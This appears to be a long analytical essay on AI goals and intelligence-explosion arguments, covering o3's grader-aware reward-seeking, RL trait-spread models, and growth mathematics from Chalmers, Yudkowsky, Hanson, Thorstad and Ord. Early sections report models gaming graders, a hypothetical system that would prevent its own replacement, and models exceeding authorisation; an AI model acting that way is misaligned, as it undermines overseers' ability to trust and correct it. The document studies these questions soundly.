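These results complicate Drexler's statement that reinforcement-learning systems do not seek their rewards. Such systems need not seek reward, since a model can learn habits that earn high scores without any concept of a grader. But o3's behaviour increasingly depended on what it believed about the grader. Although o3 was far from efficient in most domains, it had a usable picture of its own training and acted on it. Psychological modelling, a form of strategic awareness and a disposition to use both can therefore appear long before superintelligence.

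The disposition was narrow, however. Højmark and colleagues measured it on coding tasks and warn that a model may care about graders in one setting and not in another. They also can't tell from their method whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Pleasing a grader also differs from resisting shutdown or gathering resources. Companies normally add safety training before they release a model.

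The effect may also not be general. In December, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a single attempt made during a training course, and Olmo 3 has a different training history from o3. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a measurable desire to please the grader.

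OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their models had sometimes, during ordinary use and testing, gone beyond what people had authorised, which is consistent with the o3 results. Such reports seldom show why a system acted as it did, because a model that misreads its instructions can take the same action as one pursuing its own goal.

### Why such traits spread in training

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning much as a useful gene spreads through a population. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly verbal.

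The *Beam* report, which describes the training of a language model, uses a simpler equation of the same general kind. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the model's attempts, its log-odds are $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these change at a rate that depends on how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

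Here $t$ counts batches of training, $g$ is the behaviour's advantage in score, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. If the right-hand side is 0.01, a behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of attempts reaches half of them after about 460 batches. One that starts in 0.01 per cent takes about 920, only twice as long. Starting out rare therefore does little to stop a behaviour that consistently scores well from spreading, although a behaviour that never occurs can't spread at all.

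The Beam team fitted the constant on one training run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also used such predictions to reduce unwanted behaviors, like unnecessary formatting, by changing the rewards or filtering the data.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants. If training consists of 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind helps in 1 per cent of the training. Thinking about the grader might help only a quarter as much on any one task, but if it helps on all of them, its total benefit is 25 times as large. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The same reasoning favours arithmetic, careful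 reading and every other skill that works across tasks, so the model explains how reward-seeking could spread, but not whether it would spread faster than real competence.

A system that learned to seek reward would not necessarily want power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a classic reward-seeker, which wants a high score on its current task, from a system that wants to be deployed, whatever its score. The reward-seeker has little use for resources that arrive after the task ends, while the system that wants to be deployed has a reason to prevent its own replacement. That system's goal is much closer to the kind that the argument about convergent strategies depends on.

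Training can also spread traits that people want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas that the training hadn't covered, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure meant to undo them. If goals depend this much on training, a superintelligence's ability alone wouldn't determine its goals.

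High scores on such tests don't rule out a model whose goal is to please its grader, since it will also behave well if it correctly predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training can't penalise this motive while a model with it acts the same as one without it. Their experiment suggests looking for the motive by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and checking whether the good behaviour continues.

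## The argument from compounding returns to a rapid arrival

Yudkowsky's third claim is that compounding returns on cognitive reinvestment could quickly produce a general superintelligence. The claim doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own, because progress can speed up if people keep asking AI systems to help build better ones and each new system is better at that job.

People who argue about this claim often conflate whether the returns compound, whether they compound fast, and whether one project could keep the gains to itself. A savings account, for example, compounds slowly, and every customer of the bank gets the same rate.

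### Good's argument

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

He left out a step, because a machine that can design better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the step in *The Singularity*. If people built the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can build. If it is also better than people at design, it can build a machine better than the best one people can build, and therefore better than itself.

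This gives a reason to expect a next step, but not a large one. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21 per cent more capable than the original machine. If every successor is instead 10 per cent more capable than its maker, the series passes 100 times the original ability after 49 generations.

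### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, and qualifies each with the phrase "absent defeaters":

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
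3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Together they imply that AI++ will arrive before too long, again absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the process could be much slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, lack of interest and deliberate prevention all count. Diminishing returns don't count, because then the ability would be missing. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is almost trivial.

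Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Still, in 2010 he did not expect human-level AI within three decades. AI systems may already meet some definitions of it, so this premise now needs less defence.

The second premise depends on how people create AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into software has a similar limit, because a more exact copy is not more intelligent. Machine learning is different, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which supports the premise.

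The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps 100 generations.

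Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it holds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that there may also be no single scale of intelligence. Chalmers responds by replacing intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if good programmers can build better ones. He then asks which other abilities would rise along with it. An explosion in programming ability might improve scientific reasoning but do little for wisdom. It would produce a *general* superintelligence only if it raised every other ability too, or if the new programmers could build systems that had those abilities.

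Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns skill at design rather than intelligence. He is right that one case can't support a claim about a long series of machines. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind, though he thinks a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the process is more likely to stop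 it.

### Reinvestment and the nuclear pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the size of the returns as an open problem in economics. Cognitive work can bring in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which provide larger, faster or better-designed minds that do more cognitive work. Yudkowsky counts any use of cognitive work that adds to the total problem-solving ability available. For example, an AI could rewrite its own code, write a successor, build a better chip factory, or earn money to rent more servers.

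He expects the highest returns from better-designed minds, lower returns from larger or faster minds, and the lowest returns from a greater number of minds. One of his reasons is that no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual work of a human.

Yudkowsky illustrates what is at stake with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. Adding uranium bricks raised $k$, because each neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped.

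The physicist Enrico Fermi held the reaction back with a rod that absorbed neutrons and pulled it out in stages. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last, $k$ reached 1.0006 and the level doubled every two minutes. When Fermi's team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, the level had doubled 14 times and grown about 16,000-fold.

The doublings took minutes only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, when the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without them, $k$ would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought $k$ to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication factor can therefore produce slow or extremely fast growth, depending on how long each generation takes.

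Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, and nobody understands minds that well. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to name three possibilities. If $k$ is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For instance, if returns grow only as the logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work might yield 3 more, and reinvesting those 3 would raise the yield only to about 3.001. If $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, there is steady "combustion". If $k$ is well above 1 and each cycle is short, there is an explosion.

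### Evidence from brains

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for clues about returns. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, later steps should have taken much longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

The growth of brains supports the same conclusion. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with slightly less energy. If extra thinking brings little benefit, natural selection should favor smaller brains, leaving more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so more thinking must have continued to bring enough benefit to justify the energy it used.

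Time is a poor measure of how much selection occurred, though, because selection for intelligence probably became stronger as early humans competed more with their wits. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that evolution can't make much progress from tiny benefits. A mutation that raises an animal's fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and mutations with smaller benefits have smaller chances. If later improvements in intelligence had raised fitness very little, intelligence would have almost stopped evolving.

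But fitness is not the same as problem-solving ability, since a slightly cleverer person might have won many more mates without being much better at anything that helps to design a mind. Part of the gain may also have been a one-off benefit of language. The evidence counts against a model in which every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more effort, but it is too rough to show that returns would compound in an AI.

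Evolution also couldn't use the intelligence it had produced, such as that of *Homo erectus*, to plan the next change to the brain. Yudkowsky argues that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains in intelligence, a system that applied its own growing intelligence to improving itself should improve at an accelerating rate.

### Evidence from chess and computer chips

Thorstad and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from chess. Each time programmers multiply a chess program's computing power by a fixed factor, its rating rises by about the same number of points. Thorstad cites research that found the same pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and models of oil reservoirs. He concludes that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear growth in performance.

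Yudkowsky accepts the pattern for a fixed program but points to the gains from better algorithms. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. A player with a 500-point lead can expect to score roughly 95 per cent of the available points.

Whether the growth is linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same results show linear growth in rating and exponential growth in the ratio between the two players' expected scores. Neither measure settles the question, because reinvestment depends on how much a better system speeds up the next improvement, and a better chess engine doesn't speed it up at all.

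Computer chips raise a similar problem. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky notes that chips improved faster than Intel's spending on research grew. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Both statements can be true, and a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helps to explain why:

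$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once the system contributes to its own design, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth in intelligence then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the extra effort.

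Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, an AI might quickly absorb a large library or move to better hardware, or its software might need only one more clever idea. Thorstad replies that the first two are plausible improvements that needn't amount to an explosion, and that the third assumes what Bostrom had to show.

Bostrom also suggested that recalcitrance might fall as systems improve. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If so, each additional unit of capacity took less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

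The first objection is weaker than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number added each year. If the effort grew only eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. By this measure recalcitrance did fall, though less than Bostrom assumed.

The most serious objection is that capacity is not intelligence. If each *doubling* of transistors adds one unit of intelligence, then a unit required eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance rose. Assuming instead that intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors avoids this conclusion, but it implies, as Thorstad points out, that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

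### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as humans, because it comes from the problems themselves.

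Rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because the supply of research can grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose one doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months and the next needs 50 per cent more research. If the better AI does research twice as fast, the next doubling takes only nine months. If the next doubling needs three times as much research, it takes 18 months and progress slows. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The disagreement is then about whether the supply of research or the difficulty grows faster. Drugs and crops are weak evidence on that, because a better drug doesn't make drug researchers any cleverer.

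Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could hold back the whole process, as the slowest part of a job does under Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system or its developers will look for ways around an obstacle, and will choose investments with the quickest returns, such as improving code, before slower ones such as building chip factories. An investment that returned 0.1 per cent an hour would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year if it could keep compounding at that rate.

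This reply is good where people have several ways to make progress, but less convincing when all of them depend on the same slow step. If developers can learn whether a new training method works only by training a large model for three months, better code won't reduce the wait unless it shortens the training or makes small trials more informative.

Shortages of money, energy or equipment could also slow growth early on. Thorstad notes that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The laws of physics impose a final ceiling, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near it.

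Thorstad's last objection is that long periods of accelerating growth are so unusual that anyone who predicts one needs very strong evidence. But he is arguing against growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's first claim sets a different standard, that machines have a large lead over people in many domains and make no mistakes that people could predict in any. Meeting it may take much less growth, and Thorstad allows that ideas becoming harder to find may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore count less against an intelligence explosion that stops a little above human level than against one that continues to enormous levels.

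### Returns below, at and above human level

Returns on cognitive work may change as AI improves, just as the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile changed as workers added bricks. A very weak system can't improve itself. Yudkowsky suggests that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. While AI is that weak, human researchers have to make nearly all the progress, however fast the system runs.

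At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines an AI as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, running in many copies and working much faster than people. If that AI couldn't build a better AI, people couldn't either. So if an intelligence explosion is possible, it should have begun by then. He guesses that it would begin earlier, with a system well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Such a system might be excellent at computer science but poor at charming people.

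The human level could be hard to pass, because developers may have made all the easy improvements by the time an AI reaches it. Yudkowsky thinks a sudden slowdown exactly there is unlikely, because nothing known about the difficulty of building minds makes the human level special. Chess is evidence for his view, since programs continued to improve long after they overtook the best human players.

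He wrote this before large language models, however, and the human level matters for them in a way it didn't for chess programs. A model that learns from human writing has a vast number of examples up to the level of the best human work, and almost none beyond it. Progress could therefore slow near that level in fields where nobody can reliably judge a better answer. Where a computer can check the answer, as with formal proofs, the model can learn from practice instead. Returns above human level may thus vary by domain, which matters for a definition that requires efficiency in all of them.

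### Whether one project would gain alone

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about who would benefit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this, starting in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that develops tools for making better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this could work.

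Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Few people had had such a head start with such a widely useful technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team broke up, and other people developed the industry. Hanson concludes that good tools need a few important insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

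Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's results didn't help enough in producing further results. The mouse made its inventors' work easier but left their brains as they were. An AI that improved the algorithms it thinks with would gain much more from each round of improvement. This explains why Engelbart's failure isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that the improvements would come from inside one project.

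Hanson's position still allows for fast growth. He looked at earlier jumps in growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, and suggested that after the next one the economy might take between a week and a month to double. But Yudkowsky doubts that such comparisons can predict much, because everyone chooses a different one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, and someone else compared the prediction with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

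Whether a leader pulls away depends on how easily its discoveries spread. China's economy grew faster than Australia's partly because China could import knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes that gave our ancestors better brains, so they fell further behind. An AI project's discoveries spread less easily if it keeps them secret or its design is incompatible with its rivals' designs, and more easily if projects share methods, staff change employers or rivals can study its products. Chess programs improved faster once their developers began to publish the code, which made it harder for Yudkowsky to dismiss Hanson's view.

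Faster growth also turns the same head start into a larger lead. If ability doubles once a year, a project seven days ahead is about 1 per cent more capable than its rivals. If ability doubles every day, the project is 128 times as capable. But if rivals can copy each discovery within two days, it is never more than four times as capable. Yudkowsky expects growth so fast that rivals would have no time to copy anything, which is his main reason for predicting a single winner.

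| | Do returns compound? | Would growth be fast? | Would one project gain alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | No timescale given | Not discussed |
| Chalmers | Probably, absent defeaters | Within decades, perhaps years | Left open |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, within years at most and perhaps much less | Probably |
| Hanson | Yes, across the economy | Yes, with output doubling every week to month | Probably not |
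| Thorstad | Not for long enough | No | Less likely if growth is slow |

### Superintelligence without an explosion

A superintelligence could also arrive slowly. If every generation of AI is 10 per cent better than the last but takes two years to build, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, or 98 years. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year. Even with a doubling every two years, the same gain would take 20 years.

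People could reach superintelligence without compounding returns by taking another pathway that Genewein and colleagues describe, such as scaling up existing systems. Human researchers could also keep adding improvements each time an AI system can no longer improve itself.

Thorstad argues that a slow arrival would give people more time to react and rival projects more time to compete, so a single system would be less likely to dominate the world. He also thinks a slow arrival weakens the case for acting now. Later generations would know more and might be richer, and safety methods designed for present systems may not suit the ones that eventually matter. Methods designed for the rule-based programs of earlier decades, for example, might be of little use with today's neural networks.

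## How fast growth becomes under different returns

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about whether the supply of research would grow faster than its difficulty. An equation from economics includes both quantities and lets us calculate how long a given amount of progress would take.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general. For AI it reads

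$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. The left side is the speed at which $A$ rises. $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents describe the ways in which research disappoints:

- **Duplicated effort ($\lambda$).** If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they are only $2^{0.6} = 1.52$ times as fast, because some of them chase the same idea and all of them spend time coordinating.
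- **Ideas getting harder to find ($\beta$).** If $\beta$ is 0, a fixed team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes that team $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as long as the one before.

With a fixed number of human researchers and any $\beta$ above zero, percentage growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the opposite case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises with the level of technology even without added outside inputs. Traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors fall well short of this.

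AI changes the calculation because it can supply the labour. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and do it as well as people. The amount of labour is then computing power $C$ times software efficiency:

$$L = CA$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Better software now adds researchers, which raises the exponent by $\lambda$, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by $\beta$. If computing power stays constant, growth speeds up when $p$ is above 1 and slows down when $p$ is below 1. When $p$ is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

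Many discussions use a different number for the same threshold. The returns to research effort, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. During steady growth, doubling the input raises the output of research by $\lambda$ doublings, and each doubling of efficiency raises the difficulty by $\beta$ doublings. Efficiency can therefore double

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

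times before the extra difficulty cancels the extra output. Since $r$ is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and $p$ is above 1 in exactly the same cases, the two conditions are one condition. The numbers themselves differ, however. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes $r$ for the exponent $p$, so anyone who compares his figures with other people's estimates of $r$ has to convert them first.

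### Ten doublings

Each time efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, and its research output rises by a factor of $2^\lambda$. The next doubling needs $2^\beta$ times as much output. Its length is therefore the length of the last one multiplied by

$$q = 2^{\beta-\lambda}$$

If the first doubling takes time $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

or simply $nT$ if $q$ is 1. The table shows what this means for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, when the first takes six months and computing power stays constant.

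| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | $p$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 107% | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 76% | 15 days | 1.9 years |

With $r$ at 1.2, growth accelerates, but someone living through it might not notice for a while. The second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of 6, and growth becomes twice as fast only after ten doublings. With $r$ at 3, that takes two and a half doublings.

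When the first doubling takes six months in every case, the pace of growth depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Because $r$ is their ratio, cases with the same $r$ can grow at different speeds. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.25, $r$ is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 4.3 years instead of 3.7.

The starting speed can matter more than either. If the first doubling takes five years, ten doublings take 37 years even with $r$ at 1.2. If the first takes one month, ten take 14 months with $r$ at 0.8, although each doubling is slower than the last. That is faster than the accelerating process in the bottom row of the table. So acceleration and rapid arrival are different conditions, and Yudkowsky's third claim requires rapid arrival. Ord makes a similar point about danger. A single tenfold speedup of research by AI would give people a decade of progress every year, even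 if the curve otherwise kept its shape.

An $r$ below 1 doesn't bring progress to a halt if computing power keeps growing, either. Labour is the product of computing power and efficiency, so when computing power doubles once and efficiency doubles $a$ times, labour doubles $1 + a$ times. Efficiency in turn doubles $r$ times for each doubling of labour, so in steady growth $a = r(1+a)$, and

$$a = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

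If $r$ is 0.8, software efficiency eventually doubles four times each time computing power doubles. If companies doubled their computing power every year, efficiency would eventually double every three months, as long as they kept that up. How long they could do so and what $r$ is in practice are empirical questions.

### Growth towards infinity

When $p$ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first takes six months, the whole series takes about 7.5 years when $r$ is 1.2 and 2.1 years when $r$ is 3. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at that date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which is one origin of the popular term.

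Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The usual view is that the equation may describe part of the growth well and then stop applying. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect friction and limits to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before the asymptote. Human population growth is a precedent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over most of the last million years. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. If that pattern continued, the population would also reach infinity at a finite date, but its growth has slowed since the 1960s.

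Accelerating growth need not have an asymptote. It always does in the standard equation because that equation raises $A$ to a power. Suppose instead that each of $A$ researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of $A$, because having more colleagues helps each of them a little. Growth is then proportional to $A \log A$. With suitable constants, efficiency squares every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is faster than any exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date.

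Ord also gives the example of growth of 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the total gain after a year would be about 310-fold, and growth would continue to accelerate without reaching an asymptote. An observer who saw only the first three months could not tell whether the curve had an asymptote, because that depends on how the returns behave all the way up. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also want to know how the exponent has been changing.

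### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the researchers better. But improvement comes in cycles: an AI system helps to design a successor, the company builds and trains it, and the successor starts work only after that. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can have an asymptote.

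Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the amount that it adds to $A$. Ord's theorem is that $A$ rises to infinity by some finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and the second means that the gains add up without bound. Both are necessary. If only finitely many cycles happen before a given date and each adds a finite amount, the total gain by that date is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ stays bounded even after infinitely many cycles. When both conditions hold, the system completes all the cycles by a finite date, and $A$ exceeds every level before then.

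The cycles add up to a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. If the first lasts 1 year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the total approaches 2 years. But if they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 cycles to pass ten years.

One consequence is that even a huge gain per cycle can't produce an asymptote if the cycles shrink too slowly. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the $n$th cycle lasts $1/n$ years, and each cycle multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the second, the $n$th cycle lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. Only the second has an asymptote. But if both start with $A$ equal to 1, then after about two years and four cycles the first has reached a number with 620 digits, while the second has reached 3.1 and is still 98 years from its asymptote. Anyone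 worried about a sudden change should be far more worried about the first, even though the theorem rules out a singularity for it.

Doubling time, the measure used in the table above, can hide the difference. If every cycle takes six months and the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, the average doubling time falls from six months to three to one and a half. It keeps falling towards zero, even though the cycles never get shorter and an asymptote is impossible.

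In the fastest row of the table, where $r$ is 3, continuous improvement raises efficiency about 5,700-fold by month 24 and makes it infinite before month 25. If a new system instead takes over every three months, and its predecessor does all the research in between, efficiency rises only 79-fold by month 24, 350-fold by month 27 and 4,000-fold by month 30. It never becomes infinite, but ten doublings still take only about 28 months, compared with 23 under continuous improvement.

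### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the simplest case of shrinking cycles in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. When the speed doubles, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The total is

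$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

after which computing speed would be infinite.

In the growth equation, Solomonoff's assumptions correspond to $\lambda = 1$ (faster researchers lose nothing to duplication) and $\beta = 0$ (each doubling is as easy as the last). If each doubling instead took 1.41 times as much work as the one before ($\beta = 0.5$), the cycles would last 24 months, then 17, then 12, and the asymptote would move from 4 years to 6.8 years.

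However, nobody could keep halving the cycle time. Ord lists feedback loops that take decades (designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines), months (finding a better way to train a model) and seconds (rewriting the software around a model). The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good. An AI that kept rewriting its surrounding software without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements. Each of the slower loops seems to have a minimum length.

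Suppose that in Solomonoff's case no cycle can be shorter than one month. The first five cycles still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, ending at month 46.5. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later cycle now take a month.

| Doublings completed | Without a floor | With a floor of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Month 46.5 | Month 46.5 |
| 6 | Month 47.25 | Month 47.5 |
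| 10 | Just before month 48 | Month 51.5 |
| 17 | Just before month 48 | Month 58.5 |
| Infinitely many | Month 48 | Never |

After the fifth doubling, growth is an ordinary but very steep exponential, since doubling every month amounts to a factor of 4,096 a year. A floor of six months would matter much more. The first three doublings would still end at month 42, but the tenth would come at month 84.

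Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth depends on how much each one adds. A fixed amount per cycle gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, which Ord finds quite plausible. He sketches a sequence in which progress first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, then grows exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off as the system approaches some ceiling. Only the second stage would look like an explosion in the mathematical sense, though the third could bring more progress in less time. Ord suggests requiring the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

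### Training the next model

For current AI systems, the most obvious lower limit on cycle length is the time it takes to train a new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, put this at about three months for a leading system. This limit can fall, because a company can use better algorithms to shorten training as well as to improve the result. When efficiency doubles, the company can train an equally capable system with half the computation, and so in half the time, if it can split the work among enough chips.

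Retraining slows acceleration, most of all in the scenarios where it would otherwise be fastest. Suppose that without retraining, efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the company also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company needs two.

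Forethought found a larger delay from retraining in a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all the research. In one version, efficiency has to double three times before the pace of research doubles, and the curve reaches its asymptote after five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

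The two results differ because companies have time to shorten their training runs before progress becomes very fast if AI takes over research gradually. If it takes over suddenly, long training runs slow progress when their length matters most. The simulation may exaggerate this delay because it leaves out improvements that don't need retraining, such as better tools, better prompts and cheaper ways to run a finished model. It also lets training get shorter without limit, which Ord considers very unlikely, so its asymptotes are best read as dates by which progress would have become very fast.

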